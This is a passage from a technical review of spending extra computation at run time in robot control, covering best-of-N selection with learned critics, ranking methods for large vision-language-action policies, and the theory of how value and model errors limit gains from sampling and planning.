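No comparable exchange rate exists yet for robot control, but two papers have measured how error falls with extra computation. *RoboMonkey* drew 10,000 actions for each situation and compared them with the correct one. The error often followed an exponentiated power law, meaning that its logarithm was a power law in the number of samples. *Scaling Verification Can Be More Effective than Scaling Policy Learning* (2026), which also reworded the robot's instructions to get more varied actions, found the same form when it plotted error against total arithmetic. Both papers measured how close the candidates came to a known correct action. A robot has only a learned critic to choose among them, so its success rate may level off much earlier.

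Task success levels off early as computation increases. ReBRAC-v2 gained little beyond eight samples, and SORL gained little beyond four steps. Extra search also had little effect on MuZero in most tasks. *How Much Planning Is Enough?* (2026) uses this plateau to set planning budgets for frozen world models. The user specifies an acceptable loss of success, and the method tries smaller budgets on development episodes. It then fixes the budget for that model and task before the final test.

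More computation can make the outcome worse when the game continues, or a clock runs down, while the program searches. *Finding the Time to Think* (2026) studies tree search in these settings. More simulations lead to better moves for the position in which the search began, but the position may have changed by the time the move is ready. The best amount of search therefore varies during play, and a small network learns to choose it from the current observation and the planner's value estimate.

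*When to Plan* includes the delay from planning in the reward. In its main setting, a planning step takes 50% more time than a step with the fast policy. If planning took no extra time, planning at every step would be best, but if it took much longer, the fast policy would be better in all but the most unfamiliar situations.

### The case for training the gain into the policy

A policy trained to choose good actions needs no critic at run time. Zhou and colleagues compared QGF with several ways of training such a policy, all using the same IQL critic. Flow Q-learning (FQL) trains a second, single-step policy to imitate the flow policy and choose actions the critic scores higher. Q-learning with adjoint matching (QAM) trains the flow policy with the critic's gradient, without backpropagating it through every generation step. Efficient diffusion policy (EDP) uses the same one-step estimate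 of the finished action as QGF, but during training. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Method | Three cubes | Four cubes | Puzzle-4x4 | Scene | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FQL | 31.2 | 0.8 | 16.5 | 74.1 | 30.6 |
| QAM | 29.9 | 3.5 | 39.6 | 89.6 | 40.6 |
| EDP | 74.3 | 13.8 | 38.2 | 78.1 | 51.1 |
| QGF | 70.1 | 6.9 | 47.6 | 87.0 | 52.9 |

QGF and EDP perform about equally well on average, though EDP did better with four cubes and QGF did better on Puzzle-4x4 and Scene. With ten flow steps, EDP needs ten policy passes per action, which is a fifth of QGF's arithmetic by the count above and a third of its sequential passes. EDP therefore looks like the better choice on these tasks for a policy that will make many millions of decisions.

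The ReBRAC-v2 results also favor improving training before adding run-time computation. With a single sample and no refinement, the agent scored 55.1, more than any of the other three agents reached with any amount of sampling or refinement. Tarasov and Katzschmann first train the policy by imitation, then the critic with the policy frozen, then both together. Without the first two stages, the score fell from 63.7 to 54.8, a loss about as large as the gain from all the agent's extra run-time computation.

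In the one comparison available, training against a critic becomes less attractive with larger networks. On the three-cube tasks, Zhou and colleagues enlarged both the policy and the critic from 0.8 million to 3.2 million parameters. QGF's success rate rose nearly fourfold, while QAM's didn't improve. At 12.7 million parameters both methods overfitted, and QAM no longer completed the task. Zhou and colleagues attribute QGF's advantage to its policy training, which is plain imitation and doesn't have to follow a critic that is still changing. However, QAM is only one of the alternatives, and they didn't test EDP in this way.

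Some of the best results come from combining policy training against a critic with extra computation at inference. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the IQL critic with one trained on actions from a QAM policy, QGF improved greatly and outperformed that policy. QGF otherwise avoids training a policy against a critic, but this version requires it because the critic's targets depend on such a policy. ReBRAC-v2 also gained from sampling, even though its policy had already learned from the critic's gradient.

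Run-time methods are also easier to adjust. EDP has a setting that balances reward against imitation, and each new value requires another training run. Zhou and colleagues tried five values of this setting and nine guidance weights for QGF, but all nine weights could use the same trained policy and critic.

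## Do these methods work on large robot policies?

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a large neural network that takes in camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the green pepper in the pot", and outputs motor commands. Developers usually start with a network pretrained on images and text, then train it to imitate robot demonstrations. OpenVLA, for example, has 7 billion parameters and learned from 970,000 recorded episodes. The π0.5 policy that FASTER and QPILOTS used is also a VLA.

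Large robot policies often fail through clumsy movement. *Steering Your Generalists* (Nakamoto, Mees and colleagues, 2024) describes such failures in Octo, a smaller general-purpose robot policy, when it controlled a real arm. Octo lost its grip on a slippery plastic pepper, dropped a mushroom before reaching the cloth, and held on to a piece of sushi until the arm had drifted away from the pot.

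Fine-tuning could remedy this, but it takes eight A100 graphics processors for OpenVLA, and outsiders can't fine-tune a model whose owner offers only remote access. Fine-tuning can also lower success rates, as it did when Nakamoto and colleagues fine-tuned Octo on the dataset closest to their simulated test tasks. Octo's average success fell from 30% to 22%, even though that dataset was already part of its training data. Extra computation at run time, which Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026) call test-time scaling in *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence*, avoids these problems.

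QPILOTS steered a frozen π0.5 only in simulation. Tests on physical robots have mostly used methods that choose among candidate actions.

### V-GPS: one critic for many policies

Nakamoto and colleagues' method, value-guided policy steering (V-GPS), is best-of-N with a critic that also takes the instruction as input. They trained the critic, which has 25.6 million parameters, on about 175,000 demonstrations from two kinds of robot. The demonstrations had no rewards, so the team assigned a reward of 0 to the last three steps of each one and −1 to every earlier step. An action that brings the end of the task closer therefore has a higher value. V-GPS needs only samples from the policy, not its weights.

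They trained the main critic with calibrated Q-learning (Cal-QL). IQL avoids unfamiliar actions during training, whereas Cal-QL samples them and lowers their scores, stopping once a score falls to the estimated value of a reference policy. This difference affected performance at run time. The table gives Octo's success rate, in percent, at putting a simulated eggplant into a basket.

| Actions compared | IQL critic | Cal-QL critic |
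|---|---|---|
| None (Octo alone) | 49 | 49 |
| 10 | 59 | 77 |
| 30 | 47 | 81 |
| 50 | 42 | 84 |
| 100 | 35 | 63 |

When the IQL critic chose among more than ten sampled actions, Octo performed worse than it did without a critic. Nakamoto and colleagues attribute this to selection exploiting the critic's errors. With a Cal-QL critic, performance still declined, but only at a larger number of samples.

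In hardware tests, a WidowX arm attempted six tasks 20 times each. On its own, a version of Octo succeeded in 29 of 120 attempts, compared with 53 of 120 when the critic chose among 50 sampled actions. Success rates rose on all six tasks, though one task gained only a single success. The overall difference of 24 successes is unlikely to be due to chance.

The simulated results cover more policies but are less convincing. In SIMPLER, a simulator built to predict results on real robots, the same critic raised the average success of five policies by between 1 and 16 percentage points. Much of the gain came from the eggplant task. Without that task, the average for the original small Octo model rises only from 23% to 25%. Nakamoto and colleagues also tried several sample counts and selection temperatures in simulation and reported the best result for each policy.

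Cal-QL and IQL can train policies as well as critics, but here the policies never succeeded because their simple Gaussian form couldn't learn when to close the gripper. The critics were still useful for ranking Octo's actions, so run-time selection worked even though ordinary policy extraction had failed. Selection still needed sensible proposals, and the success rate was zero when the critic chose among random actions.

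### Rankers that measure closeness to a demonstration

The ranker in *RoboMonkey* learns to judge which of two actions is closer to what a human demonstrator did, rather than to estimate future reward. For each recorded situation, a program samples actions from a robot policy and groups similar ones to get a few distinct candidates. It then pairs the candidates and labels the one closer to the demonstrated action as the winner. The ranker is a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters, trained on 20 million of these comparisons to score winners above losers. Success in simulation rose from 37.5% to 46.3% as the number of training comparisons increased.

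At run time, OpenVLA proposes a few actions. The program fits a normal distribution to their movements, draws more candidates from it, and sets the gripper open or closed by majority vote. Drawing extra candidates this way takes little compute. As with planners that average plans, however, many candidates may fall between two good but different proposals, and the ranker has to reject them.

The hardware test used four tasks on a WidowX arm, each involving objects or instructions missing from the training data, with ten attempts per task. OpenVLA succeeded in 14 of 40 attempts alone, 24 with the new ranker and 12 with the V-GPS critic. The new ranker's advantage over OpenVLA alone is fairly clear, but a difference of two successes is too small to show whether V-GPS helps or hurts.

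In simulation, the ranker raised OpenVLA's success on four SIMPLER tasks by 9 points, to 47.5%. On ten longer LIBERO tasks, with both OpenVLA and the ranker fine-tuned, it raised success from 49.8% to 56.5% over 500 attempts. In the same study, V-GPS lowered OpenVLA's success in SIMPLER, although Nakamoto and colleagues had found a small improvement. OpenVLA alone averaged 5% on the same four tasks in the earlier study and about 38% in the later one, so V-GPS's critic may have had fewer easy mistakes to correct in the later study.

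Closeness to a demonstration is an imperfect substitute for value, because a different action can be just as good or better. Ranking actions by closeness can make a policy copy the demonstrator more accurately, which helps when the usual failure is an imprecise grasp, but it does not favor better strategies.

*RoVer* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses the same measure of quality with a much smaller ranker, which has 200 million parameters, only 40 million of them trained for this purpose. The ranker outputs a score and a direction in which to change the action. To create training examples, a program adds noise to a demonstrated action, then samples one action on the side of the noisy action nearer the demonstration and another on the far side. The ranker learns to order these actions and to point from each one towards the demonstrated action. At run time, the program samples several actions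 from the policy, generates more along the predicted directions, and executes the one with the highest score. The aim is similar to that of gradient refinement, but the network outputs the direction itself, so the program doesn't have to compute a gradient.

RoVer was tested in simulation on CALVIN, where the robot receives five instructions in a row. It raised the average number completed before the first failure from 3.19 to 3.33 for a policy called GR-1, from 3.61 to 3.84 for Dita and from 4.01 to 4.12 for MoDE. These are the best results across several sample budgets. For the same number of candidates, following the predicted direction worked better than adding random noise for GR-1 and Dita. The results for MoDE were less consistent, probably because MoDE outputs action chunks and the ranker evaluates only the first action of each.

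On a real Dobot arm, successes rose from 51 to 62 out of 70 attempts, ten in each of seven conditions. Eight of the 11 additional successes came with objects in positions that weren't in the training data. The underlying policy was Diffusion Policy, a specialist model, so this hardware result doesn't directly show that the method helps a large VLA.

### Selecting by the model's own confidence

A separate ranker takes extra training and may fail on unfamiliar objects. Some VLAs can rank actions without one because they generate an action as a series of discrete tokens, much as a language model generates text, and assign a probability to each possible token. The simplest rule is to sample several actions and execute the most probable. But a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of demonstrations often puts nearly all its probability on one action, so the samples hardly differ.

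Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Verifier-Free Test-Time Sampling for Vision-Language-Action Models*, propose MG-Select, which measures how much the model's predictions depend on its inputs. The program runs the model with all its inputs and again with the instruction, the readings of the arm's position, or both hidden. It then scores each candidate by

$$C = \sum_i \mathrm{KL}(Q_i\,\|\,P_i)$$

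where P_i is the distribution for token i given all the inputs, and Q_i is the distribution with some of them hidden. Suppose a token has two options, and hiding the instruction makes them equally likely. If the instruction shifts the probabilities to 90% and 10%, the token adds 0.51 to the score. If it shifts them only to 60% and 40%, the token adds 0.02. The program executes the candidate with the highest total.

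In the tests, the sum covered the first five tokens. The first token adds the same amount to every candidate because no earlier choices distinguish them, so a version that used only the first token did about as well as executing a single random sample (44.1% against 43.8% in simulation).

The cleanest hardware test left the model's weights unchanged. A Franka arm had to pick up a roll of tape and take a cup out of a bowl, with 16 attempts at each task. Success rose from 17 to 23 out of 32, which is encouraging, but the sample is small. On four other tasks, success rose from 36 to 46 out of 96, but Jang and colleagues had also trained the model beforehand with some inputs randomly hidden, so selection at run time accounts for only part of that gain.

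Tests on simulated kitchen tasks from the RoboCasa suite measured the effects of selection and the additional training separately. With 100 demonstrations per task, the model succeeded 40.2% of the time. Selection alone raised this to 43.7%, the additional training alone to 42.7%, and both together to 48.1%. Using 64 candidates instead of four raised the combined result only to 48.4%. With 300 demonstrations per task, selection alone added 0.1 percentage points.

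MG-Select avoids the errors of a learned critic, but a confident model can still be wrong. If the model matches the instruction to the wrong mug, for example, an action that depends strongly on the instruction may be more likely to reach for that mug. The method also needs token probabilities, which flow policies don't produce.

### Ranking actions by their predicted outcomes

*Cosmos Policy* (2026), from NVIDIA and Stanford, fine-tunes a single video-generation model to produce an action chunk, the camera images that should follow it, and the value of the resulting state. Best-of-N then becomes a simple form of planning, in which the program generates several chunks, predicts the outcome of each, and executes the one with the best outcome.

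The program predicts three possible outcomes for each chunk and estimates the value of each outcome five times. It checks whether most of the 15 estimates indicate success or failure and averages only those in the majority, so a single overly optimistic estimate can't determine the choice.

Demonstrations alone weren't enough to train the planner because nearly all of them end in success. When the robot was about to lose its grip on the slider of a plastic bag, the original model could fail to predict the slip. The team therefore trained a second copy of the model on 648 recorded attempts, including failures. The original model still proposed actions, and the new copy evaluated them.

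One test of planning used a two-armed ALOHA robot and difficult starting positions. The tasks were collecting scattered candies in a bowl and putting a candy into a sealable bag. Planning raised the average score by 12.5 points over the same policy without planning. The score measures how much of each task the robot completed, so the success rate may not have risen by the same amount.

A version that scored actions directly, without predicting the outcome, did worse. *Cosmos Policy* suggests that 648 attempts are too few to learn an accurate Q-function, and that predicting the next images makes better use of limited data. V-GPS worked without a world model, but its critic learned from far more demonstrations.

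### RLDX-1: sampling helped the weaker policy and hurt the stronger ones

*RLDX-1 Technical Report* (Kim, Jang and colleagues, May 2026) tests how the benefit of best-of-N changes as a policy improves. RLDX-1 is a VLA from the robotics company RLWRLD and the Korean university KAIST. In the test, a humanoid robot twists a plastic light bulb in its socket with its thumb and index finger until the bulb lights up. The measure is the number of twists attempted, so lower is better.

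After imitation learning, the policy needed 12.7 attempts on average. Kim and colleagues then applied three rounds of RECAP, a reinforcement-learning method that collects new attempts on the robot, estimates which actions helped, and retrains the policy. The average fell to 8.5 after the first round and 4.1 after the third.

For best-of-N, they trained a separate critic with an IQL-style objective to score whole action chunks, using the first-round policy's internal features as input. To make the samples more varied, they multiplied the random noise from which the policy generates each action by 1.5. In recorded data, the best of ten samples scored clearly above the average only when this factor was above 2, but at those settings the policy occasionally produced actions that were unsafe to run on the robot.

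With eight samples, the first-round policy's average fell from 8.5 attempts to 4.9, and the standard deviation fell from 2.8 to 1.3. Sampling therefore gave most of the improvement that came from two more rounds of training. A larger search didn't help, since the average with 32 samples was 5.7. The same procedure made the later policies worse. It added 2.3 attempts to the second-round policy's average and 2.2 to the third-round policy's, which rose from 4.1 to about 6.3.

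Kim and colleagues conclude that sampling is mainly a form of exploration. It can recover good actions that a less developed policy rarely chooses, but it may move a nearly converged policy away from actions that are already near-optimal. They see it as a complement to further training rather than a replacement.

This explanation fits how best-of-N works, since a nearly converged policy proposes similar, good actions and leaves the critic little to choose between, while the added noise makes the proposals worse. But the critic may also be part of the cause. It relied on features from the first-round policy, so it may have scored the later policies' actions less accurately. Testing the later policies with the added noise but no critic, and again with a critic retrained for each one, would help separate these explanations. The evidence also comes from only one task on one robot.

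### How long can a robot wait?

The acceptable delay depends on how much movement each decision produces. On the computer that controlled the WidowX arm, Octo took 75 milliseconds to choose an action alone and 120 milliseconds with V-GPS and 50 samples. The arm normally takes a new action every 200 milliseconds, so the extra computation did not slow it down.

Larger models exceed that limit. With 16 candidates, *RoboMonkey* took about 650 milliseconds per action on an H100 GPU, or roughly 1.5 actions a second. The demonstrations used to train its ranker ran at five actions a second. *RoboMonkey* drew most of its candidates from a fitted distribution, and sampling all of them from OpenVLA would have taken about 1.1 seconds.

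With planning, *Cosmos Policy* took around five seconds to choose a two-second chunk of actions, even with a separate GPU for each candidate. If the robot stops while it plans, it stands still about 70% of the time. Executing each chunk in full reduces the number of searches but slows the robot's reactions.

Some of the delay is avoidable because every candidate starts from the same images and instruction. Dai and colleagues process these inputs once and reuse the result, which cuts the time for ten candidates from 414 to 93 milliseconds. A similar change reduced MG-Select's delay by 45% with four candidates. Kim and colleagues cut RLDX-1's time per step from 71.2 to 43.7 milliseconds by reorganising its calculations on the graphics processor.

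The success rates above mostly come from tasks where objects stay still until the robot touches them, so a slow decision delays the robot but rarely causes a failure. When objects move, the scene can change between the camera image and the action, and a carefully chosen grasp may close where the object used to be.

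## Why do errors in the value function limit the gain?

Faster hardware would let a robot compare more actions before it moves, but the benefit depends on the critic, because a search for the highest score tends to find actions whose scores are too high. The harm depends on the kind of error, and an error that ruins one method can leave another unaffected.

### The optimiser's curse

Suppose a critic scores several actions in one state, and its error for each action is zero on average. Let Qᵢ be the true value of action i and Q̂ᵢ its score. Call the action with the highest score i\* and the truly best action b. Then

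$$\mathbb{E}[\hat Q_{i^*}] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[\hat Q_b] \;=\; Q_b \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[Q_{i^*}]$$

The highest score is at least as high as the best action's score, which on average equals the best action's true value. Since no action is worth more than the best one, the chosen action is worth less, on average, than its score, even though no single score is biased. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed this in *The Optimizer's Curse* for decision analysis, where a company might estimate the value of several projects and pick the one with the highest estimate.

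If three options are all worth 0 and the errors in their estimates are independent and normal with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate averages 0.85. This overestimate shrinks as the options' true values move further apart. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected their earlier article, which had understated the effect for options of unequal value. When neighbouring options differ by 1, the chosen option's estimate exceeds its true value by 0.54 on average, and the chosen option is the best of the three 73% of the time. When they differ by 3, the average overestimate falls to 0.07 and the best option is chosen 98% of the time.

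An inflated score doesn't always lead to a bad choice. When all three options are worth 0, the estimate is off by 0.85, but no other choice would have been better. The inflated score does harm if it becomes a training target for the critic, as in Q-learning with a maximum over actions.

Suppose the true values of the actions a policy proposes are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the critic adds independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 2. The scores then have a variance of 1 + 4 = 5 and a standard deviation of 2.24. The highest of 16 normal draws is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the chosen action's score is on average 3.95 above the mean. Differences in true value account for one-fifth of the variance in the scores, so the action's true value is on average only one-fifth of 3.95, or 0.79, above the mean. With a perfect critic,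 the gain would be 1.77.

| Samples | Apparent gain | True gain | Gain with a perfect critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.30 | 0.46 | 1.03 |
| 16 | 3.95 | 0.79 | 1.77 |
| 32 | 4.63 | 0.93 | 2.07 |
| 1,000 | 7.25 | 1.45 | 3.24 |

In general, the true gain is the perfect critic's gain multiplied by the correlation between scores and true values, which is 0.45 here. Sixteen samples with this critic give a slightly smaller gain than three with a perfect one. More samples still help, however many the program has already drawn, because a higher score remains evidence of a higher value.

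Multiplying every score by 0.2 would make the chosen action's score correct on average, but it would not improve the choice, because the same action would still have the highest score.

The curse also applies to methods that follow the critic's gradient. *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (2018) explains why in the case of policy training. A small step along the critic's gradient raises the critic's score at least as much as any other step of the same length, but it raises the true value at most as much as an equal step along the true gradient. If the critic starts out right on average, its score therefore rises by at least as much as the true value, and usually by more.

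### When more samples make the choice worse

Performance can fall as N grows only if the errors depend on the action. Critics learn least about actions that are rare in the data, so their estimates for those actions are the most likely to have large errors.

Suppose the critic perfectly scores 99% of the actions a policy proposes, and the true values of these actions have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The other 1% shove the cube off the table. Each of these has a true value of −5, but the critic scores it 10. Best-of-N then picks a shove whenever the sample contains one.

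| Samples | Average score of the chosen action | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | −0.05 |
| 4 | 1.38 | 0.79 |
| 8 | 2.09 | 0.93 |
| 16 | 2.99 | 0.76 |
| 32 | 4.25 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 7.26 | −2.25 |

The score keeps rising as N grows, so it can't be used to detect that performance peaks at around eight samples. A low average error doesn't make a large N safe either. This critic's average squared error over the policy's actions, the usual measure of accuracy, is 0.01 × 15² = 2.25, compared with 4 for the noisy critic, yet more samples always helped with the noisy one.

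Large errors can reduce the gain even if they don't favour bad actions. Suppose all actions have the same distribution of true values as before, but for 10% of them the critic adds an error with a standard deviation of 10. With four samples, there is a 66% chance that none of them has such an error, and the average gain is above 0.67. With 1,000 samples, the highest score almost always comes from the unreliable 10%. That score averages about 25, but only 1/101 of it comes from the action's true value, so the gain falls to about 0.25. The gain stays above zero because the unreliable actions are as good as the others on average.

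### Which errors matter to each method

Suppose the critic overrates every action by 0.5 whenever the cube is near the edge of the table. In such a state, the offset doesn't change the ranking of the actions, so best-of-N picks the same action it would without the error. The gradient with respect to the action doesn't change either, because the offset is constant. But a planner compares plans that end in different states, so the error can change which plan it picks. With a horizon of three and γ = 0.99, a plan that ends near the edge is overrated by 0.99³ × 0.5 ≈ 0.49.

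An offset is harmless to best-of-N and gradient refinement only in the state where it occurs. Temporal-difference training passes it back to earlier states, where actions that push the cube towards the edge then score too high, which distorts the ranking of actions.

| Error in the critic | Best-of-N | Gradient refinement | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same offset for every action in a state | No effect | No effect | Favours plans that end in overrated states |
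| Every score doubled | No effect | Doubles the step | Gives the terminal value too much weight against predicted rewards |
| Small, rapid ripple | Can only swap actions of nearly equal value | Can reverse the step | Little effect on sampling, but can mislead gradient-based planning |
| One rare action greatly overrated | Picks it whenever the policy proposes it | Matters if the slope leads there | Matters if the policy would take it after the last simulated step |

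A planner with a short horizon may work despite critic errors that make best-of-N fail, and vice versa. A single measure of the critic's accuracy therefore can't predict how well all three methods will work.

### Accurate values with the wrong slope

Take the true value Q = −(a − 1)², whose slope at a = 0.6 is 0.8, and add a ripple to it:

$$\hat Q(a) = Q(a) + \varepsilon \sin(a/\delta), \qquad \hat Q'(a) = Q'(a) + \frac{\varepsilon}{\delta}\cos(a/\delta)$$

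With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, no score is wrong by more than 0.01, so best-of-N can only misrank actions whose true values differ by less than 0.02. But the error in the slope can be as large as ε/δ = 10, so near a = 0.6 the critic's slope ranges from −9.2 to 10.8. A refinement step with β = 0.1 should move the action from 0.6 to 0.68, but a tiny change in the starting action could make it land anywhere between −0.32 and 1.68.

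The reverse can also happen. A critic that is too high by 100 everywhere has a huge value error and a perfect slope.

Ordinary training fits only the critic's values, but D'Oro and Jaśkowski (2020) point out in *How to Learn a Useful Critic?* that policies trained with the critic's gradient never use those values. They prove that the error in the policy update is at most a constant times the critic's average slope error at the policy's actions. At run time, the error in a refinement step is β times the slope error. When D'Oro and Jaśkowski tried training the critic on slopes alone, with a learned world model supplying the target slopes, training tended to get stuck in degenerate solutions, so they kept a term for the value error. *Distributional value gradients for stochastic environments* (2026) starts from the same problem and extends slope training to environments with random outcomes.

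Errors that create steep slopes in the value function move the action furthest, because an ordinary gradient step is longer where the slope is steeper. *Robust Control with Gradient Uncertainty* (2025) warns that a policy trained too aggressively may exploit these false slopes.

All-or-nothing rewards make the problem worse. In *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing*, Na and Lee (2026) built a task with one state and actions between −1 and 1, where the reward is 1 in a narrow band around 0.5 and 0 elsewhere. A critic trained with a standard method had irregular scores and noisy slopes across the range. Even a perfect critic would give a gradient method no useful slope, because the true value is flat on both sides of the band and jumps at its edges. Best-of-N with the same perfect critic would succeed if any sample landed in the band.

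Averaging the critic's scores over nearby actions removes much of a ripple. For example, averaging over random perturbations of the action with a standard deviation of 0.003 shrinks the ripple above to about 1% of its height and reduces the slope error from 10 to 0.11, without changing the slope of the underlying curve. Na and Lee build this kind of smoothing into the critic's training.

### What a value error can cost a planner

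A planner with a perfect world model can still lose return if its terminal value is wrong. Let V\*(s) be the value of acting optimally from state s, and let ε be the largest error in the estimate V̂(s) over all states.

With a horizon of one step, the planner picks the action with the highest r + γV̂(s′). In the worst case, the best action leads to a state that V̂ underrates by ε and another action leads to a state that it overrates by ε. The planner may then pick the other action even if it is worse by 2γε. If this happens at every step, the total loss is

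$$2\gamma\varepsilon\,(1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \cdots) = \frac{2\gamma\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

*Plan Online, Learn Offline* (2018) notes that there are tasks where the loss is exactly this large.

For longer horizons, Efroni, Dalal and colleagues (2018), in *How to Combine Tree-Search Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, supply the missing step. Taking the first action of the best H-step plan is the same as planning one step ahead with a better value estimate, namely the one that H − 1 steps of planning produce from V̂. Each of those steps multiplies the largest error by γ or less, because V̂ enters the calculation only after a discount, and taking a maximum over actions can't enlarge an error. Replacing ε with γ^{H−1}ε gives

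$$V^*(s) - V^{\text{planner}}(s) \;\le\; \frac{2\gamma^H\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

With γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, the limit is 198 for H = 1, 194 for H = 3 and 121 for H = 50. A horizon of three, as in TD-MPC2, lowers the limit by only 2% compared with H = 1. The formula also covers H = 0, where a program picks the action with the highest Q directly and ε is the largest error in Q, and the limit is 200.

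*Plan Online, Learn Offline* and *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning* (Sikchi, Zhou and Held, 2020) give a smaller limit, with 1 − γ^H in place of 1 − γ. For the same three horizons it is 198, 65 and 3.1. The limit is smaller because both proofs assume that the planner completes each plan before making another, a simplification that Sikchi and colleagues acknowledge. The planner then relies on the faulty estimate once every H steps instead of at every step. These figures also assume a perfect model, and correcting the model's errors is a main reason to replan, so they are not grounds for a robot to stop replanning.

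### Model errors and the choice of horizon

A learned model adds an error at each simulated step. Let κ be the largest such error, measured in value: the difference between r + γV\*(s′) as the model predicts it for an action and its true average. For a planner that replans at every step, the limit becomes

$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\left[\gamma^H\varepsilon + (1 + \gamma + \cdots + \gamma^{H-1})\,\kappa\right]$$

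A longer horizon shrinks the first term and enlarges the second. The table uses γ = 0.99 and ε = 1 again.

| Horizon | Perfect model | κ = 0.005 | κ = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 198 | 199 | 202 |
| 3 | 194 | 197 | 206 |
| 50 | 121 | 161 | 279 |

Going from H to H + 1 steps removes (1 − γ)γ^H ε from the bracket and adds γ^H κ. The extra step therefore improves the guarantee only if κ is smaller than (1 − γ)ε. At γ = 0.99, the model's error per step has to be below 1% of the critic's error. This condition is demanding because one more simulated step reduces the weight of the terminal value by only 1%.

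Sikchi and colleagues measure the model's error differently, by how much its next-state probabilities can differ from the true ones. If that difference is at most ε_m per step, the predicted and true distributions over states can differ by up to tε_m after t steps. Their limit also includes a term for the search failing to find the best plan. They conclude that lookahead helps when the critic's errors outweigh the model's, which they expect when data is scarce. *Look Before Leap* (2025) draws the same conclusion from a similar analysis.

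If κ is constant, the limit always either falls or rises as the horizon grows, so the best horizon would be the shortest or longest possible. But real models usually get less accurate as the simulation goes on, so the best horizon can lie in between, where one more step would add more model error than the value error it removes. This fits the finding that Dream-MPC sometimes did worse with a horizon longer than the one used in training.

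### Why the losses are usually smaller

If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the discounted return can't exceed 100, so a guarantee that the loss is at most 198 is useless. Even with ε = 0.1, the bound allows a loss of about 20.

The limit is so high partly because ε is the largest error in any state, including states the robot never visits. The calculation also assumes that errors favour the wrong action by the full amount at every decision. In practice, similar states often have similar errors, which cancel when the planner compares them. For example, if the critic overrates both possible end states by 0.5, the planner's choice doesn't change. If the best action is better than every other by more than 2γε, a one-step planner always chooses it.

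When values are smooth and actions are continuous, small errors reduce the true value even less. If the critic adds an error of 0.1a to the earlier example, Q = −(a − 1)², the peak moves from 1 to 1.05. The critic's score there is off by about 0.1, but the true loss is only 0.05² = 0.0025. Halving the error would cut the loss to a quarter of that.

*Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes a similar point about whole policies. It treats one-step lookahead as a step of Newton's method, which solves equations by repeatedly using a straight-line approximation. Near the solution, each step roughly squares the error, so a fairly good value estimate can give a very good policy. This advantage depends on starting close enough to the solution, and planning further ahead moves the starting point closer. In the paper's example of a simple linear system, one-step lookahead with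 a poor estimate can produce an unstable controller, while any horizon above some threshold gives a stable one.

Typical losses should therefore be far below the worst case, but it is too optimistic to assume that errors are random and harmless. A search favours actions whose values are overestimated, so it may encounter large errors more often than their frequency in the data suggests.

### Best-of-N with an imperfect reward model

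Huang and colleagues' theory covers this selection effect. In their setting, a language model (the reference policy π_ref) generates N answers y to a prompt, and a learned reward model picks one. True rewards lie between 0 and R_max. Here ε is the reward model's root-mean-square error for that prompt, averaged over answers from the reference policy. A few rare answers can therefore have very large errors, as in the cube example.

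The other important quantity is coverage, which measures how readily the reference policy produces the answers of a better policy π\*:

$$C = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*}\left[\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

If 1% of the reference policy's answers are correct and π\* gives only those, in the same proportions, then C = 100. A lower C means better coverage.

Huang and colleagues prove that no method that uses only samples, their probabilities and the reward model can always avoid a loss of about √C·ε relative to π\*. The loss can be this large because the errors may all fall on the answers that matter. If all the squared error falls on 1% of answers, the typical error on those answers is ten times ε.

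For best-of-N, they prove that once N is somewhat larger than C, the loss is at most a constant times

$$\frac{R_{\max}\,C\,\log(R_{\max}/\varepsilon)}{N} + \sqrt{N}\,\varepsilon$$

The first term falls with N because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good answer. The second grows because best-of-N can make an answer up to N times as likely as it is in a single sample, which can multiply the average squared error by up to N and the typical error by up to √N.

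The best N balances the two terms and gives a loss that shrinks in proportion to ε^{2/3}, up to logarithmic factors. If the reward model became 1,000 times more accurate, this guarantee would improve only 100-fold, while the best possible guarantee would improve 1,000-fold. A better proof can't close the gap, because Huang and colleagues construct cases where best-of-N does this badly for every N. In other cases, the loss does grow with √N.

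Best-of-N does much better under the stricter condition that π\* makes no answer more than C_∞ times as likely as the reference policy does. With N a little larger than C_∞, the loss is then at most about √C_∞·ε. In the example with 1% correct answers, π\* makes every correct answer exactly 100 times as likely, so C_∞ and C are both 100 and best-of-N is close to optimal. Best-of-N can fall further short of optimal when a few answers are much better than the rest and π\* strongly favours them, because C_∞ can then be enormous while C stays small.

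Their alternative, inference-time pessimism, doesn't always choose the top answer. It gives each answer a weight proportional to how far its score r̂(y) exceeds a threshold λ, and a weight of zero below the threshold:

$$w(y) = \max\left(0,\ \frac{\hat r(y) - \lambda}{\beta}\right)$$

The program sets λ so that the weights of the sampled answers average 1, then uses rejection sampling to draw an answer with probability proportional to its weight. With scores of 0, 0.2, 0.6 and 1 and β = 0.2, λ is 0.4 and the weights are 0, 0, 1 and 3, so the method picks the top answer 75% of the time and the next one 25%. A larger β spreads the probability more evenly across the answers.

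With a suitable β and enough samples, the loss is at most a constant times √C·ε, which matches the best possible guarantee. More samples don't weaken this guarantee, because β alone controls how strongly the scores influence the selection. But the right β depends on C and ε, which are usually unknown.

In a test on school mathematics problems, using the smallest of four reward models to pick the highest-scoring of 8,192 answers from a small language model lowered the language model's accuracy by 5.6%. The pessimistic method, with β tuned, left accuracy about the same. Pessimism made less difference with the two largest reward models, where both methods raised accuracy by 12–13%.

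### What carries over to control

These theorems are not specific to text, so they also apply when a robot chooses a single action by best-of-N, with the critic as the reward model. In control, N should therefore depend on the critic's errors and on how often the policy proposes good actions, not just on the available computation.

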